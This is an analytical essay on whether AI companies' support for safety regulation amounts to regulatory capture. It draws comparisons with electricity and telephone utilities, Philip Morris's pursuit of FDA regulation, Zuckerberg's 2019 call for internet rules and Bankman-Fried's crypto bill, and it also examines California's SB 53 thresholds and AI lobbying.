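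Reformers' influence explains the timing of the laws better than executives' influence does. Executives most plausibly shaped the terms, especially the limits on competition, which angry customers don't usually ask for. But some reformers wanted those limits too. Richard Ely, an economist at Commons's university, argued in 1900 that two telephone companies could never do the work of one. *The Competitive Years* presents Vail as borrowing from Ely, but one of AT&T's licensees had made a similar argument in a pamphlet two years before Ely did, so it isn't clear who deserves credit for the idea.

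Insull does fairly well on the tracing test. His speech came nine years before Wisconsin's law, the law's main terms match his, and Commons had worked on the same study as him. The bargain also lasted for most of the century. But the states could copy Massachusetts and the railroad commissions, so most would probably have regulated electricity without him, perhaps with less protection from competition. Vail came after the first state telephone laws, so he can't have started them. He more plausibly influenced the 1921 Act, which came after he had argued for a single regulated system for years.

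### How far the comparison with AI goes

Insull and Vail offered officials a fairly complete design before officials had one of their own, much as Anthropic did with its safety policy in 2023. In both periods, regulators also depended on the companies for technical knowledge. The utilities wanted to be regulated by one state commission instead of many cities, and OpenAI similarly wants one federal law instead of many state ones.

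Electricity and local telephone service were plausible natural monopolies, meaning one company could serve a whole area more cheaply than two. By contrast, several companies sell frontier AI models to the same customers, and none of the main proposals would give any of them an exclusive territory or have the government set prices. A utility commission could also check a company's rates against its accounts every year, whereas an AI regulator would have to judge the risk of disasters that may never have happened.

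Altman's 2023 licensing proposal comes closest to the utilities' bargain, since a new company would have needed the government's permission to compete at the frontier. But Insull offered to let public officials set his prices, while Altman proposed no price controls. If licensing had kept new companies out, customers would have had to rely on competition among the few licensed companies to keep prices down.

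## Tobacco, social media and cryptocurrency: three later appeals for rules

Insull and Vail offered to accept regulation in exchange for protection from competitors. Later executives in tobacco, social media and cryptocurrency also hoped that supporting regulation would win public trust, which their companies had lost or never had. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, asked for federal regulation for nearly a decade before a law passed in 2009. Mark Zuckerberg asked for new internet rules in 2019, but Congress did very little in response. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was promoting a Senate bill when his company collapsed in November 2022.

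### The cigarette companies' promise of 1954

On 4 January 1954, cigarette makers and tobacco growers' groups published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. Experiments on mice had recently strengthened the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The sponsors replied that there was no proof of this and added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They promised to pay for research through a new committee, with a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" in charge and an advisory board with no stake in the industry. *TIRC Announced*, which reprints the text, repeats an estimate that the advertisement was aimed at 43 million Americans.

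The sponsors weren't asking for regulation. They were offering to look into the danger themselves, which made regulation seem unnecessary.

Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco visited experts in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. The research committee did little to settle the question. In a 1989 survey of scientists it had funded, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

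Teague's review doesn't prove that the company presidents who signed the advertisement knew it was false, and some people in the industry apparently expected the cancer findings to be disproved. But the companies kept publicly denying the danger for more than 40 years, while their own scientists wrote the opposite. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that Philip Morris and other companies had broken racketeering law, and the appeals court agreed in May 2009. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) quotes the appeals court's finding of "deceits perpetrated with knowledge of their falsity".

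Congress passed its first health law on cigarettes in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The law required a warning on every pack. In return, as Glantz and colleagues describe, it barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising, and the companies later cited the warnings in their defense when sick smokers sued.

### Why Philip Morris asked for regulation

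In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Philip Morris then began to campaign for a law granting it, though a lobbyist for one of its competitors called the company's positions "nuts."

In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone used the company's own papers to find its reasons for seeking regulation. They searched the archive in 2004, retrieved more than 18,000 documents and used about 3,000, mostly from 2000 and 2001. In March 2001, senior vice president Steve Parrish told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate company again. Executives also thought regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of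 the time than from a later Democratic one.

Philip Morris tested its public explanations for supporting FDA regulation before using them. Members of 12 focus groups found business reasons, such as predictability, more believable than moral ones, so the company emphasised predictability. In a poll it commissioned, half of adults had an unfavourable view of the company, but 35% did once they knew it supported FDA regulation.

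Philip Morris also worked on the bills directly. Its law firm drafted model legislation. When its chief lobbyist learned that a senator's draft would make it easier to sue cigarette companies, he told the senator's staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any such bill. In 2001 the company's public relations firm apparently prepared talking points and a letter to colleagues for a congressman whose bill the company publicly said it didn't back. A Philip Morris lawyer told one representative that it was "a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because the effort would look less pro-tobacco. Philip Morris also planned to divide public health groups, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005).

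This is much better evidence of motive than anything available about the AI companies, but it covers only part of the campaign. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a stronger bill than the ones it had helped with in 2001. When McDaniel and Malone wrote, the archive held no documents from 2004, and they suspected that the company knew the stronger bill would fail. That seems less likely in hindsight, because Philip Morris was still supporting similar bills in 2009, when one passed.

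### What Philip Morris got

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | Tobacco Control Act, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Large warnings with pictures |
| "Light" and similar terms | Keep them | Banned without FDA approval |
| Changes to ingredients | None that would spoil the taste | No such limit |
| Nicotine | No power to remove it completely | FDA can reduce it but not to zero |
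| Lower-risk cigarettes | Judged by the effect on individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population |
| The 1965 limits on state action | Keep them | Partly repealed, so states can restrict advertising |

The company therefore lost on most of these points, but it won an important exemption. The law banned other flavours in cigarettes but not menthol. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* describes this as a compromise that was widely thought to have secured Philip Morris's support. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of the American market, and more than three-quarters of African-American smokers preferred them.

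R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the largest companies after Philip Morris, opposed the law. Philip Morris made about half of the cigarettes sold in America, including Marlboro, the leading brand. Competitors have to advertise to persuade Marlboro smokers to switch, so limits on advertising protect Marlboro. Higgins (2009), in *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris*, quotes a Reynolds spokeswoman making a similar argument, that with less advertising "whatever trend is in place is likely to stay in place". New products would also need FDA approval, while those already on the market in February 2007 wouldn't. Reynolds had called an earlier version the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades", according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

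Some health experts were just as critical. Landman reported that Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris", partly because it would make it harder to introduce less harmful products. Early in 2009, Barker's *Thank You for Regulating* advised Congress not to regulate tobacco until it could write a law without heavy industry influence. Glantz and colleagues objected that the companies would get non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific committee. They also argued that health groups had negotiated the main terms when Republicans were in power and could have got more after the 2008 election.

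Most of the large health groups supported the law anyway. Tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, and cigarettes were exempt from the consumer protection laws that covered other dangerous products. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded to Higgins that the law might strengthen Philip Morris, but said the important thing was to "shrink the total market for tobacco products".

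These groups had also shown that they were willing to oppose Philip Morris. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign Opposes Philip Morris' Cynical FDA Proposal* attacked the company's plan, which would have stopped the FDA from banning the word "light". That opposition probably explains much of the difference between the two columns of the table. The Senate passed the law in June 2009 by 79 votes to 17.

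Both sides' predictions have held up fairly well. Ten years later, Philip Morris still sold about half of America's cigarettes, but the share of adults who smoked had fallen from about 21% to 14%. Smoking was already declining, and taxes and e-cigarettes contributed too, so the law doesn't account for the whole drop. The FDA has also used the law to keep many fruit- and sweet-flavoured e-cigarettes off the market, a product hardly anyone was thinking about in 2001. The menthol exemption still stands, however. The FDA proposed a ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

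### Zuckerberg's four subjects

Zuckerberg, who later argued for open AI models, published "The Internet needs new rules" in the *Washington Post* on 30 March 2019. Facebook was in serious trouble. A year earlier, the public had learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Two weeks before the article, a gunman had used Facebook to livestream part of an attack on two mosques in New Zealand. The article also ran in German, Irish and French newspapers (DW, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg calls for internet regulation*, 2019). Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, called it "a huge shift" for the company.

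Zuckerberg (2019), in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, the version on Facebook's website, asked for rules on four subjects:

- Harmful content: outside bodies would set standards and measure companies against them, and every major service would report quarterly on what it removed.
- Elections: governments would set common standards for verifying political advertisers, and cover advertisements about divisive issues as well as candidates.
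- Privacy: more countries would adopt laws like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), preferably as one global framework.
- Data portability: people could move their data from one service to another.

Facebook already did much of this. It published reports on what it removed, kept a public archive of political advertisements and had to comply with the GDPR in Europe. A law based on these practices would have cost Facebook little, but it would have cost smaller competitors more.

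Portability was different, because it could help users leave Facebook. Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had built its platform for outside developers for this reason. But internal emails that a British parliamentary committee published in December 2018 showed the company using the same platform against a competitor. When Twitter launched its video app Vine in 2013, a Facebook executive proposed stopping Vine's users from finding their Facebook friends on Vine, and Zuckerberg approved.

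Later documents cast doubt on the removal reports too. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave regulators and journalists thousands of internal pages. In one, staff estimated that Facebook acted on as little as 3–5% of hate speech. The company had reported publicly that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found well over 90% before any user complained. Both figures could be true. If people post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, of which its software found 38, the company can report a rate of 95% even though 960 messages are still online. The estimate dates from 2021, so it doesn't show what Zuckerberg knew when he wrote the article. But the difference between the figures illustrates the risk of letting a company choose the number it reports, which also applies to AI transparency laws that let developers design their own tests.

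Zuckerberg was more specific in later testimony. In October 2020 he told a Senate committee that Congress should update Section 230, which limits websites' liability for what their users post. In March 2021 he proposed to a House committee that large platforms should keep this protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing illegal content. Under his proposal, they wouldn't be liable for individual posts that those systems missed. Facebook already had such systems and thousands of moderators. The chief executives of Google and Twitter were more cautious at the same hearing. Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write Section 230, has argued that weakening it would help Facebook because smaller companies couldn't afford the lawsuits and moderation.

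Between 2019 and 2025 Congress passed no general privacy law, no data portability law and no change to Section 230. A bipartisan privacy bill cleared a House committee 53 to 2 in 2022 but never reached the floor, partly because California's representatives didn't want it to override their state's law. Congress did act on narrower problems. In 2024 it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and in 2025 it gave platforms 48 hours after a complaint to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent. Neither law came from Zuckerberg's four subjects. The EU went much further with its Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires outside audits and reports on removals, but European officials had their own reasons for that, independent of his article.

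### Bankman-Fried and the Senate crypto bill

Bankman-Fried had more reason than Zuckerberg to expect a law. He testified to the Senate Agriculture Committee on 9 February 2022, and in August its leaders, Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. The bill would have let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulate direct trading in bitcoin and similar assets. At the time the commission could pursue fraud but regulated only contracts based on the assets' future prices. The bill would also have required exchanges to protect customers' property and deal with conflicts of interest.

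Bankman-Fried publicly supported the bill. Blockworks' *Sam Bankman-Fried Backtracks on Crypto Regulatory Framework* described him as the fourth-biggest political donor in the country. On 12 October he said in Washington that FTX was "totally on board with regulation", according to The Block's *Bankman-Fried ‘totally on board’ with crypto regulation* (2022).

A week later Bankman-Fried published *Draft of Digital Asset Industry Standards*, a set of standards for the industry to follow until Congress acted. *Debate heats up over digital assets industry standards* (Misthos and Pettigrove, 2022) lists the subjects they covered, including hacks, the listing of new assets, consumer protection, sanctions and stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar). Bankman-Fried wrote in the document that it was only a draft and that parts of it might be wrong.

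The part on decentralised finance, or DeFi, drew strong opposition. DeFi users trade through software, without a company holding their money. Bankman-Fried wanted to leave the software unregulated but thought websites offering Americans access to it might need licences and have to check their customers' identities. Erik Voorhees, the founder of the trading service ShapeShift, pointed out that exchanges such as FTX already had these obligations. Under the proposal they would spread to "every front end access point to the world of DeFi", as Blockworks' *Sam Bankman-Fried Proposes ‘Respect’ for OFAC in Crypto Regulatory Framework* quotes him. The proposal would therefore raise costs for FTX's competitors while hardly changing its own.

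Voorhees also objected on principle to making the industry enforce government sanctions. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Erik Voorhees and the battle for crypto's soul* (Roberts, 2022) covered the argument between the two men. About the same time, someone leaked a revised draft of the Senate bill, and DeFi developers concluded it might force them to register as if they were exchanges. Bankman-Fried revised some of his proposals within days and said he didn't want to censor DeFi.

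FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, 23 days after he published the standards. Billions of dollars in customer deposits were missing because FTX had secretly let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend them. Most of that money was already gone when he published the standards, which included advice on consumer protection. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

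Days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter in a private message that his support for regulation had been "just PR". This is weaker evidence of motive than Philip Morris's memos, which executives wrote while planning the campaign. Bankman-Fried was describing his motives after the fact, in a desperate situation, and later said he had been venting. The missing deposits are better evidence that he didn't expect regulators to look closely at FTX.

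The bill lost momentum almost at once. Critics called it the "SBF bill", and it expired in January 2023 without a committee vote. This was unfortunate in one respect, since FTX's customers had needed rules on customers' property. But the law might not have protected most of them, because FTX's main exchange was based in the Bahamas and officially closed to Americans.

The idea behind the bill survived the bankruptcy. The CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, had asked for the same authority at the February 2022 hearing and asked again three weeks after the bankruptcy. In July 2025 the House passed the CLARITY Act, which would also put the CFTC in charge of much direct trading in digital assets. By then other crypto companies were doing the lobbying. So the policy didn't depend on Bankman-Fried, although he had been its best-known supporter for about a year.

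### Comparing the appeals

| | What they asked for | What they knew privately | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette companies, 1954 | Trust in research they would fund | At least one company's chemist had found evidence of a link with cancer | Researchers who linked smoking to cancer | No federal health law until 1965 |
| Philip Morris, 2000–2009 | FDA regulation with limits | It would improve the company's image and might avoid harsher rules | Reynolds, Lorillard, some health experts | A stricter law than it first wanted |
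| Zuckerberg, 2019–2021 | Rules on four subjects, then conditions on Section 230 | Facebook had cut off a competitor's access to data | Wyden, some smaller companies | Almost nothing from Congress |
| Bankman-Fried, 2022 | A CFTC bill and industry standards | FTX had misused customers' money | DeFi developers | The bill died |

Internal documents settled the argument about Philip Morris's motives in 2000 and 2001, which its public statements could not have done. Very few such documents exist for the AI companies. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's private 2022 paper on the EU's AI Act, which shows more clearly than Altman's speeches what the company wanted. Lawsuits may eventually produce more. Until then, there isn't enough evidence to say confidently whether Altman or Amodei is sincere.

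Motive was also a poor guide to the quality of the law. Philip Morris wanted regulation for selfish reasons and had a record of deceiving the public, yet the Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA real power over cigarettes. The health groups improved the result by rejecting the company's first offer and negotiating for years. By contrast, California's legislators weakened SB 53 late in the process to satisfy the bill's opponents, and no group as influential as the health groups made them restore the audits.

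Bankman-Fried's collapse shows that influence can be fragile when it depends on one person's reputation and money. Amodei's influence on the agenda has a similar weakness, since senators repeat his forecasts largely because of who he is. A clause already in a statute is much safer. California's definition of a safety framework would still be law even if Anthropic had a scandal as bad as FTX's.

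## Do these cases amount to regulatory capture?

Most of these cases don't amount to regulatory capture, at least by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires proof that an industry deliberately and effectively moved policy away from the public interest. Some critics accuse AI companies, Anthropic above all, of seeking rules so strict that smaller rivals couldn't comply, while others accuse the companies of using talk of safety to keep the rules weak. The evidence for the second accusation is somewhat better, though most of it concerns trade associations and private meetings, and very little concerns essays.

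### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

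Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). He compared AI to a "real and mysterious creature" that people would have to understand and tame. But his remedy was mild. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

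Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a formal reply published a week later, Amodei wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics", as quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He listed Anthropic's work with federal agencies and argued that the company had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

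Sacks was wrong to blame Anthropic for the state laws. Scott Wiener released his first outline of a California AI bill before Anthropic published its safety policy, and Clark had complained that New York's RAISE Act was too broad. States considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many of them on subjects such as deepfakes that have little to do with Anthropic.

The claim about start-ups is also hard to reconcile with SB 53, the state law Anthropic had most recently endorsed, because the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Amodei had praised this distinction between larger and smaller companies a month earlier. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said Anthropic wanted to avoid hurting competitors or even being accused of it.

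Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) summarises his claim that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. The worry was more reasonable than it had been in 2025, because Amodei was now asking for mandatory tests and a government power to block models.

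People who allege regulatory capture can also benefit from the allegation. Sacks has invested in start-ups, and Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, question the sincerity of companies and investors who allege capture when it suits their interests. This does not refute Sacks's argument any more than Anthropic's commercial interests refute Amodei's.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a version of the charge that doesn't depend on anyone lying. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers support it because it brings them customers. In R Street's account, AI safety advocates are the Baptists. Anthropic is an awkward fit because it would have to be both, but the theory explains why proof of Amodei's sincerity wouldn't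 settle whether a rule is good.

### Would testing rules crush Anthropic's rivals?

Eric Miller, who advises on technology and regulation in Washington, set out the argument in more detail in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compared Anthropic to a maker of brand-name drugs that designs an approval process for generic drugs so expensive that no generic ever reaches the market. He found the same purpose in three of Amodei's positions:

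- Independent testing, with a government power to block models that fail. Miller argued that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that limits on open models would push business customers toward paid services such as Anthropic's.
- Compliance rules. Anthropic can hire people to follow complicated rules, he wrote, but "a ten-person start-up cannot".
- Export controls on chips. Miller thought these had failed, because China responded by spending billions on its own chip industry.

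The argument about chips is different from the other two. If the controls created a stronger Chinese chip industry, as Miller believes, they are a poor way to protect Anthropic from competition. They may still be bad policy, but a policy isn't regulatory capture if it backfires on the company that wanted it.

The argument about start-ups depends on which companies a rule covers. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover only developers with very large AI revenues or research budgets, so it would exempt any ten-person start-up.

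Miller has a stronger case on open models. After the Chinese open model Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models, dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a joint letter against American restrictions on open models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. Three days after Miller's article, Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

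His denial seems accurate, but a rule can burden open models without banning them. Anthropic's framework would let the government restrict a model already on sale in extreme cases. A company can comply by switching off a closed model, but it can't comply for an open model once people have copied the weights, so it has to be much surer of an open model before release. Open models might pose enough extra risk to justify this burden, since nobody can recall a dangerous one. But the rule would also help companies that sell closed models, including Anthropic, and Amodei doesn't address that in his reply.

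### Can safety work weaken regulation?

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use safety techniques to avoid or soften regulation. They build on law professor Tim Wu's 2003 account of how developers designed file-sharing software to get around copyright law. Similarly, a company that trains AI on synthetic data can argue that privacy laws don't apply because the data describes no real person. Yew and Judge add that companies can use technology to influence future laws.

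Yew and Judge's main example is safety testing. Companies describe their tests as rigorous, which makes voluntary promises based on those tests look sufficient. They also describe the science of testing as "nascent", which makes a detailed law look premature and more research look like the sensible next step. Companies fund some of that research, and the research makes their tests more credible. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire so that a wildfire has less to burn.

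Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047 fits the pattern well. He wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and Wiener narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. OpenAI had also said that the science of risk evaluation was at an early stage, in a 2023 reply to a government request for comment.

The claim that the tests were immature was probably true. People with no financial interest in AI companies also thought so, and a legislator could have accepted the claim on its merits. Yew and Judge say they aren't arguing that the techniques fail to protect people. They describe how such techniques can influence the law, but don't establish what legislators would have done without that influence.

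Later events also partly contradicted Yew and Judge's argument. California's SB 53 made voluntary frameworks a legal duty. The companies' own rules helped that law pass, because a state can more easily require something that several companies already do. But SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and set its own risk limits, which is the self-governance Yew and Judge had in mind.

### Studies of industry influence

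Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each saw a list of ways companies might influence policy and said which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
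| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Control of information about AI systems | 9 |
| Executives' or engineers' status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured American AI policy at that point. They mainly feared that companies would win weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and one of them said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter much "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps most companies out. A former congressional staff member suggested that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

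These results suggest that agenda-setting is the most visible channel, and essays are one way to set an agenda. But the table counts how many interviews mentioned a channel and doesn't measure how strongly that channel affects policy. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly for convenience. The interviews also took place before any state had passed a frontier safety law, so there was very little policy to capture.

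Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to influence public debate and cases where companies broke laws or stretched their meaning. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

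They conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but their method can't support that because, as they acknowledge, they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. A company that breaks copyright law may deserve a penalty, but it hasn't captured the copyright office by doing so. Carpenter and Moss would also want to see a policy that changed because of the company's actions.

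*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for one kind of influence. US agencies often ask for public comments before they write a rule, and companies might use their comments to overwhelm officials with technical information that only the industry has. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal consultations on AI, extracted the sources each one cited, and compared comments of similar length.

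Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Governments, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators.

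This is good evidence about comments, but citations are a poor measure of an AI company's influence. OpenAI can describe its own unreleased models without citing anyone, and officials may pay more attention to that than to 50 academic papers. Trade associations, many of which speak for the same companies, cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate that businesses did. Companies also meet privately with officials, and those meetings produce no comments to count.

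OpenAI and Anthropic each got only part of what they requested in their comments on the AI Action Plan. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. The plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, but it did not address copyright. Anthropic had asked for tighter export controls and more government testing, and the plan included some of each.

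A serious risk of capture might be a reason to have no AI safety rules at all. In the 2025 article *AI safety and regulatory capture*, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, Metcalf sees "enormous potential" for capture in this field. The technology is complicated, the stakes are high, and a few companies hold most of the power. Metcalf also finds the existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate, but argues for caution rather than for abandoning safety rules. Dickinson goes further and would rely mostly on general laws against fraud and negligence, partly because companies organise to influence a new law while the public, whose losses are spread across many people, does not.

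Metcalf's caution seems the better response. Companies can also capture policy by preventing rules, as most of Wei's experts feared, so declining to regulate doesn't protect against capture. The sensible course is to examine whom a particular rule helps.

### Testing California's $500 million rule

SB 53 is a good law to examine because it is in force and New York has since adopted a similar one. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

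The compute threshold excludes almost everyone. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used in 2024 and 2025, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training. At that speed, reaching the threshold of 10^26 calculations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour.

The threshold also excludes some very good models. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals about six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, which is 3% of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model reached about 38%. Newer open models are bigger, and some may exceed the threshold.

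OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly meet both tests. The most questionable exemption is for a well-funded company with no product to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after he left OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company trained a model above the compute threshold, it would still have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework.

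No one seems to have published a reliable figure for the cost of compliance. If a company needed ten extra employees at $400,000 a year each, plus $2 million a year for lawyers and outside testers, compliance would cost it $6 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Do the main duties apply? | $6 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | No | 30% |
| $100 million | No | 6% |
| Just over $500 million | Yes | 1.2% |
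| $5 billion | Yes | 0.12% |
| $50 billion | Yes | 0.012% |

The biggest companies do have an advantage. Even if the $50 billion company spent five times as much on compliance as the smallest covered company, it would spend 0.06% of its revenue, compared with 1.2% for the smaller company. But spending 1.2% of revenue is unlikely to drive anyone out of business, and that $6 million is about 4% of the cost of the training run that brought the company under the law. Without the revenue test, the same costs could ruin a company with $20 million in revenue.

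The revenue test also partly answers an objection to compute thresholds. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller companies that can't comply, because computing keeps getting cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $140 million training run would cost about $17 million after six years. Ball would rather regulate companies than models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also published a proposal to target large developers. SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue test, so a small company that crosses the compute threshold would take on only the lighter duties.

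Start-ups therefore gain from the exemption. Anthropic may gain too, because competitors of its size now have to publish the kind of framework it already had. The congressional staff member described this motive to Wei and colleagues, and it is more plausible than a plot against start-ups.

Carpenter and Moss's standard starts with a specific account of the public interest. Newsom's expert group provided one, which is that the public should learn about the risks of powerful models and independent evaluators should check what companies report. This account could be wrong, for example if the reports turn out to be useless.

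Capture also requires that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry's. The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million, which helped smaller companies, the opposite of what Sacks alleged. The change also went against the experts' advice not to judge by company size. The loss of the audits and the cut in the maximum penalty helped every large developer, including Anthropic.

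The last requirement is that the industry intended the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. This is fairly easy to show for the late cuts, because lawmakers made them to satisfy opponents, mostly trade associations. It is much harder to show for Anthropic, because the company endorsed the bill after the cuts and there is no public evidence that it asked for them.

The $500 million rule isn't capture in Sacks's sense, but the late cuts to SB 53 come close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get regulation weakened. New York's governor negotiated similar cuts to the RAISE Act. Still, legislators often give something up to pass a bill, and the public got a law it didn't have before. Weak capture is a plausible description of the cuts but not a proven one, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and economists needed decades of price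 data to argue about the electricity commissions.

### Lobbying, election money and jobs

Essays are the cheapest way to influence policy and the easiest to study, but companies also pay lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023. Industry hired 85% of the AI lobbyists working there in 2023. In Brussels that year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with companies and their associations.

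The companies that published the best-known essays didn't spend the most on lobbying. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

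Election spending soon far exceeded those sums. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules. It started with more than $100 million. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards. That gift was almost 28 times what the company had spent on federal lobbying in 2024.

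Most of the early money therefore supported lighter rules. Money can also influence legislation without persuading anybody. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Legislators elsewhere could see that they might face the same opposition if they sponsored a similar bill. An essay can't make that kind of threat, and when a legislator quietly drops a bill, researchers have almost no evidence to trace.

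People also move between companies and government. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral and lobbied for changes to the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. A senior aide to Senator Chuck Schumer joined Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Sriram Krishnan went the other way, from Andreessen Horowitz to the White House as an AI adviser. These moves aren't confined to one side of the debate, as Tarun Chhabra went from Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic.

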